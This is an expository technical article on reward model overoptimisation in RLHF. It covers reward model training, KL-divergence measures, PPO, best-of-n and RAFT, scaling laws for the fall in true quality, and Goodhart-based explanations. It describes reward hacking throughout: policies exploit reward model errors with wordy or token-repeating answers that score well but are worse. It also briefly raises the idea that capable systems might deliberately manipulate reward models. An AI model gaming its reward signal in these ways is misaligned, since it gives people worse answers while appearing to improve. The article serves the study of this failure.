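# Reward model overoptimisation: how tuning hard against a learned preference model lowers true quality, in filtering methods and in reinforcement learning

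## Preference models and the methods that optimise against them

Reward model overoptimisation can occur when developers tune a language model to give answers that people prefer. Collecting human judgements is slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the predictions are imperfect, past some point further tuning keeps raising the score while the answers get worse.

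The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method OpenAI published for an earlier model, InstructGPT. Developers first fine-tuned (further trained) a language model on about 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people. They then trained a reward model on comparisons between answers to 33,000 prompts, and finally optimised the language model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Laboratories have since added other stages, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. They still need a learned score for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a reply is tactful or well judged.

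The policy is the language model being tuned. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. The starting model, also called the reference policy or initial policy, is the policy before optimisation.

### From paired answers to a score

Annotators usually pick the better of two answers to a prompt rather than score each one. Picking is easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the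 reason for the choice. The chosen answer is correct, longer and more cautious, and a reward model trained on this pair could learn to reward any of these traits.

The labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75% of pairs.

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with a single numerical output. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and gives a score, r(x, y). To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, it sets

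P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising, over all labelled pairs, the average of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

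Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push the two scores much harder. With the scores in their original order, widening the gap from 1 to 3 raises the probability to 0.95 and cuts the loss to 0.05, so the pair has little further influence on training.

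The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score has no meaning by itself, and an answer that scores 2.0 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1.0 on another. Experimenters therefore often shift the scores so that the starting model's answers average zero.

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on about 112,000 labelled pairs from a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. On pairs kept out of training, the model scored the annotator's choice higher 75% of the time. That is respectable given how often people disagree, but the score still contradicted the recorded preference on one pair in four.

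### Proxy reward, true reward and overoptimisation

The proxy reward is the score from an imperfect reward model. The true reward is the quality that developers want, which nobody can measure directly. Experimenters often represent it with a gold reward, the score from a stronger reward model that stands in for human judgement. Overoptimisation means optimising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward begins to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

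Reward hacking is any way of collecting reward without doing what the designers intended, such as using a bug in a game's scoring. Overoptimisation is a narrower term for the decline in true reward as optimisation against a proxy continues. An exploit is a single answer that the reward model scores highly although its true quality is low. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident but unhelpful answers, and the repetition of rare tokens (the words or word fragments from which a model builds text) that happen to raise the score.

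Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may earn a high proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward no longer tracks quality.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To compare light optimisation with heavy optimisation, researchers need a measure of how far the policy has moved. The standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π for the tuned policy and π₀ for the starting model. Then, for a prompt x,

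KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the starting model gives each one half the time. If the tuned policy gives one of them 90% of the time, its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

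The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and small changes add up in longer answers. If tuning makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more probable, the log-ratio for the whole answer is almost 10 nats.

The order of the two distributions matters, which is one reason KL divergence is not strictly a distance. In the order above, the divergence grows large when the tuned policy often gives answers that the starting model would almost never give. Such answers probably resemble little in the reward model's training data.

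KL divergence can also serve as a brake. Instead of maximising the expected proxy reward alone, developers commonly maximise

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Liu and colleagues explain the reason for the penalty: without it, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

This objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state as

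π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ).

The best policy under the penalty is thus the starting model with each answer reweighted by its score. A one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1, even if the lead comes from an error in the reward model. An answer that has zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability whatever its score.

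### Proximal Policy Optimization

Nobody can compute that solution directly because there are too many possible answers. Developers approximate it through training, and most of the early studies used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

In each round of PPO, the current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training program subtracts the KL penalty from each score. For a single answer, this penalty is β times the log-ratio between the current policy and the starting model. A separate network, the value model, estimates the expected penalised score, and the advantage is the actual penalised score minus this estimate. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The next round uses new answers from the updated policy.

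The "proximal" in PPO refers to a limit on each update. PPO clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. With a clip setting of 0.2, which Dong and colleagues used, a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage stops contributing to the policy gradient once its probability passes 0.12.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from a very recent version of itself, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the starting model. Many small steps, each permitted by clipping, can still take the policy far from the starting model. In experiments without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

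One successor to PPO is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It drops the value model and instead compares each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same prompt. A reward model can provide the scores in both algorithms.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n involves no training of the policy at all. The starting model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest proxy reward. The model's parameters stay as they were, but the answers that come out follow a new distribution, tilted towards high scores, and that distribution has a KL divergence from the starting model like any other:

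KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived from ranks instead of scores. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n such values has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. This result doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, so a perfect reward model and a useless one lead to the same divergence at the same n, provided that neither produces ties.

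The formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83 nats for n = 16 and 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats for n = 1,000, so about sixty times as many samples produce a little over three times the divergence. Going further soon takes a lot of computation. Coste and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, where generating and scoring the answers to 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours of GPU time.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers present as exact, is in general only an upper bound, because a real language model can write the same answer twice. It is exact if scores are continuous and no two answers tie. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n then returns the good answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as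 n increases.

For free text, the correction is usually small. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000 and no answer more probable than one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.002 nats. For yes-or-no questions, or prompts with one obvious short reply, the formula can greatly overstate the divergence.

A model's answers can also change greatly while the KL divergence stays modest. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n for the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the starting model's answers. At n = 1,000 this is 992 nats, against 5.91 in the usual direction. Best-of-n returns only answers that the starting model could have written, but it almost never returns those that the reward model ranks low, which make up most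 of what the starting model writes.

### RAFT and other filtering methods

Best-of-n has to pay for n answers every time a user asks something. Filtering methods pay during training instead: they sample answers, keep those with the highest proxy reward and fine-tune the policy on them. Reward rAnked FineTuning, or RAFT, is the version at the centre of the dispute that later sections follow. Dong and colleagues describe one round of it in these steps:

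1. Take a batch of prompts (2,048 in their language experiments) and have the current policy write K answers to each.
2. Score the answers with the reward model and, for each prompt, keep only the one with the highest score.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the answers kept, with the same training method that developers use for human-written examples.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated policy, and stop when the reward no longer rises.

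With K set to 16 or 32, the process typically took 10 to 12 rounds.

Answers are ranked within each prompt because Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Picking the five highest-scoring answers overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another, whose best score is only 0.6. Picking the best answer to each prompt keeps all five prompts in the training set.

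RAFT uses only the ranking of the reward model's scores. It trains on the top answer in the same way whether that answer beats the runner-up by 0.01 or by 10, whereas PPO makes a stronger update when the advantage is larger. RAFT also never trains directly against a bad answer, so discarded answers become less likely only because the chosen ones become more likely. The basic algorithm has no KL penalty, though Dong and colleagues describe an optional version that subtracts β times the log-ratio from each score before ranking.

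Unlike best-of-n, RAFT repeats the selection over many rounds. Dong and colleagues iterate because the gain in average reward from a single best-of-K selection grows at most with the square root of log K, so increasing K soon adds little. But iteration also removes the limit that a single selection places on how far the policy can move from the starting model. If fine-tuning copied the best-of-32 distribution perfectly, a second round would select the best of 32 answers, each already the best of 32. This is equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the starting model, a divergence of 5.9 nats. Ten perfect rounds would reach about 34 nats, which is out of reach for direct sampling. Real fine-tuning copies imperfectly and uses only one answer per prompt, so the actual divergences will differ, but the effect still compounds because each round starts from the policy that the last one produced.

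RAFT is closely related to ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), expert iteration, and the rejection-sampling fine-tuning that Meta used for its Llama 2 chat models. The term "rejection sampling" can be confusing because Gao and colleagues use it as another name for best-of-n, which involves no fine-tuning.

PPO, best-of-n and RAFT can all run against the same reward model, which exposes them to the same errors. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve answers and to make them worse, but that the two methods look much more alike when compared by proxy reward. Dong and colleagues expected RAFT to be more robust to reward errors because it relies on rankings, but they saw the gold reward rise and then fall under both RAFT and PPO. The dispute is whether the choice of method changes the failure itself or only how quickly it happens.

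## How true quality rises and then falls in controlled experiments

To find out whether two methods fail in the same way, researchers have to fit a curve to true quality measured at many points along each run. This is very expensive with human judges, because quality changes only a little from one point to the next, so each point needs a large number of labels. In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. This was the founding measurement of overoptimisation, and many later studies have copied its design.

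### A gold reward model in place of people

The gold reward model came from InstructGPT. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons, and it had 6 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, explains why OpenAI chose this size over 175 billion. The larger reward models might have predicted preferences somewhat better, but their training was less stable and PPO needed much more compute with them. In early trials, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies. The gold model has errors, but they don't affect the measurement, because its score is defined as the true reward in the experiment.

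The experiment had four steps:

1. Take GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human-written example answers. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters.
2. Have the policy write pairs of answers to the same prompts, score them with the gold model, and mark the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which 10% stayed out of training as a test set.
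3. Train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining 90,000 comparisons.
4. Optimise the policy against one proxy, with best-of-n or with PPO, and score its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

Unlike human labels, these labels contain no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score is always marked as preferred. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold scores, but the results were noisier. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance. They shifted all scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation better than the starting model's average answer.

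Researchers can measure best-of-n at thousands of values of n without drawing new samples for each, using a method from OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law*. They draw one large batch of answers, rank them by proxy reward, and consider every possible subset of size n. The estimate is an average of the answers' gold scores, each weighted by the share of subsets in which that answer ranks highest. With four answers and n = 2, there are six subsets. The highest-ranked answer comes top in three, the next in two, the third in one and the last in none, so the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The same batch works for every n up to the batch size.

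The published curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave differently. One riddle asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was the correct one, "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes that scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the correct answer's.

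### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀).

For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Gao and colleagues said in replies to readers that they used KL mostly because earlier work did.

In both methods the gold reward rose, flattened and fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Two simple formulas fitted the gold curves well:

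best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and each reward model. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient of the same name. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon it stops improving.

The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A chart caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

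The table works through one example of each law. The coefficients are invented for illustration and do not come from the experiments.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| Illustrative coefficients | α = 0.6, β = 0.12 | α = 0.36, β = 0.12 |
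| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | 54.6 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 25 nats | 403 nats |

In the best-of-n example, the gold reward peaks at about 1,400 samples per prompt. Sixteen samples already give a reward of 0.59, or 79% of the maximum. At 60,000 samples the reward has fallen only to 0.70. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, so best-of-n experiments can show the start of the decline but hardly ever the full loss.

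Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy, and its law declines more gently. At twice the distance where each law peaks, the gain in true quality is zero under the best-of-n law but 61% of its peak under the reinforcement learning law, whatever the coefficients. PPO needs more KL divergence for the same effect, however, so equal distances do not mean equal amounts of optimisation.

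The slope of the reinforcement learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which cannot be right for a real policy. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting curve predicted later parts of the runs much worse. A power of d also works but requires a third constant, and the best fits used such small powers that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one. The formula summarises the data well, but nobody derived it from a theory of how reward models fail.

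*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as selection by a proxy gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The best-of-n law can produce all four if α and β are allowed to be negative. Both constants were positive in the curves fitted to the 2022 experiments, which means that the proxies were good enough to help at first but flawed enough to do harm later.

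### Predicting results beyond the data

A curve with two free constants can fit many shapes, so the best evidence for the best-of-n law is that it predicted later results. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the gold reward followed the predicted curve. That range matters because, according to OpenAI's post, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation had usually reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

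This was a real forecast, but it covered a fairly short range, since taking 60 times as many samples increased d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the constants to the early part of each run and checked them against the rest. This is a weaker test, because they had chosen the formula after experimenting with all their curves.

The formula used for the best-of-n horizontal axis is also only an upper bound on the KL divergence. At n = 60,000, a result from Beirami and colleagues guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no answer has a probability above about one in 70 billion. A riddle with a two-word answer can't meet that condition, so for some prompts the true KL divergence was probably lower than the formula gave.

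Gao and colleagues could predict the proxy reward, which the policy was maximising, less well than the true quality of the answers. The proxy reward looked nearly linear in d, but a straight line fitted it badly, and their formulas underestimated it at large distances.

The reinforcement learning law also fits results from direct alignment methods, although it was not designed for them. These methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward and found that the same formula related d to the policy's win rate. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

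### The effects of reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimise. With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy size, while β fell as size increased. The formula for the peak has β inside an exponential, so a small drop in β has a large effect. In the illustrative example, cutting β from 0.12 to 0.10 moves the peak from 55 to 181 nats and raises its height from 0.89 to 1.35.

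More comparisons also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but only above a threshold. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimising against them raised the gold reward little. To test whether the small datasets simply gave too few training steps, Gao and colleagues trained for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. The average loss on test pairs went from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693, and the gold reward did not change. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons, with the same number of steps, lowered the loss to 0.655 and did substantially better.

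Larger reward models improved faster once past the threshold but did not reach it much sooner. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues said it might be a quirk of their set-up. They also suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of how they reached that loss, but found only weak evidence for this. The constants α and β showed no clean trend as the dataset grew, so the 2022 paper gives no law for dataset size comparable to its law for model size.

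As expected, a 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Surprisingly, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster. The comparison covered only two policies, though Gao and colleagues repeated it with a much larger reward model and saw similar curves.

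Newer work suggests that this depends on the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using reward models that compare two stories and name the better one. When the reward model wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130, although the largest policy also reached the highest peak. When the reward model gave only a verdict, larger policies ended up with better gold ratings. Raychev and colleagues located the peaks by training step, whereas Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, but the newer results still cast doubt on the 2022 finding as a general rule.

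Gao and colleagues also used their law to estimate what would happen if developers collected fresh labels and trained a new reward model at intervals. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, that the constants stay the same in each round, and that the distances add up. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds instead of one raises the gold reward by βd log k. In the illustrative example, four rounds would add 1.23 to a gold reward of 0.89. That gain seems implausibly large, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formula must stop holding when rounds become short.

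Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 and 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled new answers from the current policy. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. But most variants gained little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

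### What the gold model cannot measure

The main limit, according to Gao and colleagues, is that the experiment captures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model. Real training has a second mismatch, between the labels and what people want. Labellers may choose an answer that merely looks right, and a policy can learn to produce such answers. The experiment can't detect this failure because its gold score counts as the truth.

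The published version of the paper adds that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Gao and colleagues' largest proxy had the same architecture as the gold model and half as many parameters, so the two could well make some of the same mistakes. When both overrate an answer, the experiment counts it as good. The smooth improvement with reward model size may therefore be partly due to larger proxies being more similar to the gold model.

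The laws also come from one family of models, one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings, although Gao and colleagues saw similar curves in WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. The policies of 2022 also could not manipulate a reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought that more capable systems might do so and that the trends could then break.

### How the peak grows with more comparisons

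The missing law for data is the subject of a paper from September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much gold reward a given number of comparisons, M, can support, and how far a policy should move from the starting model as M grows. Their answer is that the achievable gain scales roughly as

√min(log M, KL).

The theory behind it treats answers as random draws. Every possible answer has a gold reward taken independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The starting model chooses without regard to reward. The tuned policy chooses after seeing the results of M comparisons. Two separate limits then apply to its average gain:

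gain ≤ σ√(2 KL) and gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The first limit comes from a standard inequality in information theory, which here gives gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimising the right-hand side over t gives σ√(2 KL), so a policy that stays close to the starting model can't be much better than it, however good the reward model is.

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM compared answers that suit the prompt. As in best-of-K selection, the expected gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of these limits, even when the labels are noisy.

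The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow in step with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, this means n should grow in proportion to M.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design on a larger scale. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. For each of ten values of M between 600 and 300,000, they ran best-of-n with the trained proxy on 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

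For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks (R²), compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The returns on extra data therefore fall off steeply. A 500-fold increase in comparisons raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

The evidence for the square root is much weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. A line in plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √log M. When the labels were clean, however, statistical tests favoured √log M for both larger proxies. The difference would matter for very large datasets, where a further 500-fold increase would produce as much gain as the first under log M but only about 77% as much under √log M.

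The way M grew also complicates the result. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and updated the reward model once per 600 comparisons. At M = 600, the proxy had been trained on two prompts with a single update, while at M = 300,000 it had been trained on 1,000 prompts with 500 updates. The curve therefore mixes the effects of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training, which the 2022 check with repeated passes had tried to separate.

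Aouad and colleagues then replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 answers by exponentials of their proxy scores, as in the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. The peaks followed the same law, with an R² of 0.991 for the smallest proxy (0.992 under best-of-n) and 0.970 for the largest (0.972 under best-of-n). How the peaks grow with data seems to depend on what the proxy has learned and hardly at all on which of the two methods is used.

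Label noise did not change the pattern much either. When the gold model's preferences set only the probability of each label, a third of the labels came out differently, yet √log M still explained about 95% of the variation for the smallest proxy. The pattern also did not require normally distributed rewards, since the gold scores were skewed towards low values for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

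This usefully revises the 2022 picture by tying the height of the peak to the amount of data. It also casts doubt on the threshold of 2,000 comparisons. The 2026 curve starts at 600 and needs no separate flat stretch, perhaps because its proxies were far more capable language models before training on any comparisons.

But the new law describes only the peak. The theory assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. Optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the true reward on average, so the gain only levels off. Real reward models are not ideal estimates, and describing the fall after the peak still requires something like the β term of 2022.

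The experiments also stopped at about 8 nats for best-of-n, short of the 10 nats in the 2022 forecast. If gold reward was still rising at n = 8,192 for the best-trained proxies, their recorded peaks are too low. Exponential tilting also only reweights answers that the starting model has already written. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, so nobody has yet shown that the law holds for PPO or repeated filtering, which can both move far beyond those answers.

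## Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

The fitted curves describe the fall in true quality but do not explain it. Random errors in the reward model's scores are enough to explain why the proxy reward climbs faster than the true reward. Explaining why the true reward drops past some point requires something more, such as bad answers that the reward model ranks above good ones.

### A worked example

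Suppose a starting model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, and the reward model misjudges only the rarest.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 0 | 1.2 |

This reward model is excellent by the usual tests. Its scores have a 0.98 correlation with the true reward. When two random answers differ in quality, it scores the better one higher 99.4% of the time.

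Best-of-n returns an ordinary answer only if all n samples are ordinary, which has probability 0.799ⁿ. It avoids exploits only if none of the samples is one, which has probability 0.999ⁿ. The probabilities are therefore:

- ordinary: 0.799ⁿ
- good: 0.999ⁿ − 0.799ⁿ
- exploit: 1 − 0.999ⁿ

Multiplying each probability by the matching reward and adding up gives

expected true reward = 0.999ⁿ − 0.5 × 0.799ⁿ

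expected proxy reward = 1.2 − 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ − 0.5 × 0.799ⁿ.

At n = 21, for instance, 0.999ⁿ is 0.979 and 0.799ⁿ is 0.009, so the expected true reward is 0.979 − 0.0045, or about 0.97.

| n | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 40.8% | 58.8% | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 21 | 0.9% | 97.0% | 2.1% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
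| 100 | 0.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.37 | 1.13 |

The average true reward peaks at n = 21 because the benefit of another sample shrinks much faster than its risk. Another sample helps only if every earlier one was ordinary, and the probability of that falls by a fifth with each draw, while the chance that the new sample is an exploit stays at one in a thousand. From n = 512 onwards, the selected answer is worse on average than a single random one. As n grows further, the true reward approaches 0 and the proxy reward approaches 1.2.

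### Random noise widens the gap but need not cause a fall

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional kind is the simplest. If a score equals true quality plus noise, selecting for high scores favours both better answers and answers whose scores were raised by noise.

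The normal distribution gives an exact formula. Let the true reward R have mean μ and variance σ_R², and let the proxy reward be S = R + Z, where Z is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ_Z². If both are normally distributed, the average true reward of answers with proxy reward s is

E[R | S = s] = μ + (s − μ) × σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_Z²).

The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 4 points above the mean has an expected quality only 2 points above the mean.

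This explains why true reward lags behind the proxy. With μ = 0 and both variances equal to 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average proxy reward of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29, so the gap and the true reward have both almost doubled. The fraction is positive however large the noise, so in this model a higher score always means a better answer on average.

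The link between proxy and goal can weaken without any harm to the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the Goodhart effect weak when further optimisation becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful. They proved that under normal noise the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring items shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. In another case they studied, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. The correlation among the top items then reaches exactly zero, and their average quality levels off, at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1.

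Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extended the result to best-of-n with bounded true rewards. They proved that increasing n never lowers the expected true reward if the noise is independent and log-concave, a thin-tailed class that includes the normal and Laplace distributions. Heavier-tailed noise can make it fall as n grows, which matters for whether staying close to the starting model helps.

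The noise must also be independent of quality, and real reward models may well violate this condition. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true reward of 1 and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5. The other half are bad, with a true reward of 0 and noise of standard deviation 1. Half of the good answers score above 1, compared with 16% of the bad ones, so mild selection favours good answers. But one bad answer in 740 scores above 3, compared with one good answer in about 32,000, so bad answers outnumber good ones by more than 40 to 1 above that score.

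Gui and colleagues proved more generally that if the noise is normal but its spread depends on the answer's quality, the highest scores eventually come from the quality level with the widest spread. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than choosing at random. In their simulations, some proxies with this flaw lowered true quality despite ranking accuracy as high as 0.83.

The three-answer example is an extreme case of errors that depend on quality, with no error on good or ordinary answers and an error of 1.2 on every exploit. Calling these errors "noise" would be misleading, because drawing more samples makes them more likely to turn up instead of averaging them out.

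### Answers unlike the training data

Exploits of this kind can arise because a reward model learns from a limited set of answers. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term extremal Goodhart for selection that pushes a system into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The learned relationship may be a simplification that works only for typical cases, or the relationship itself may change at the extremes. They give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

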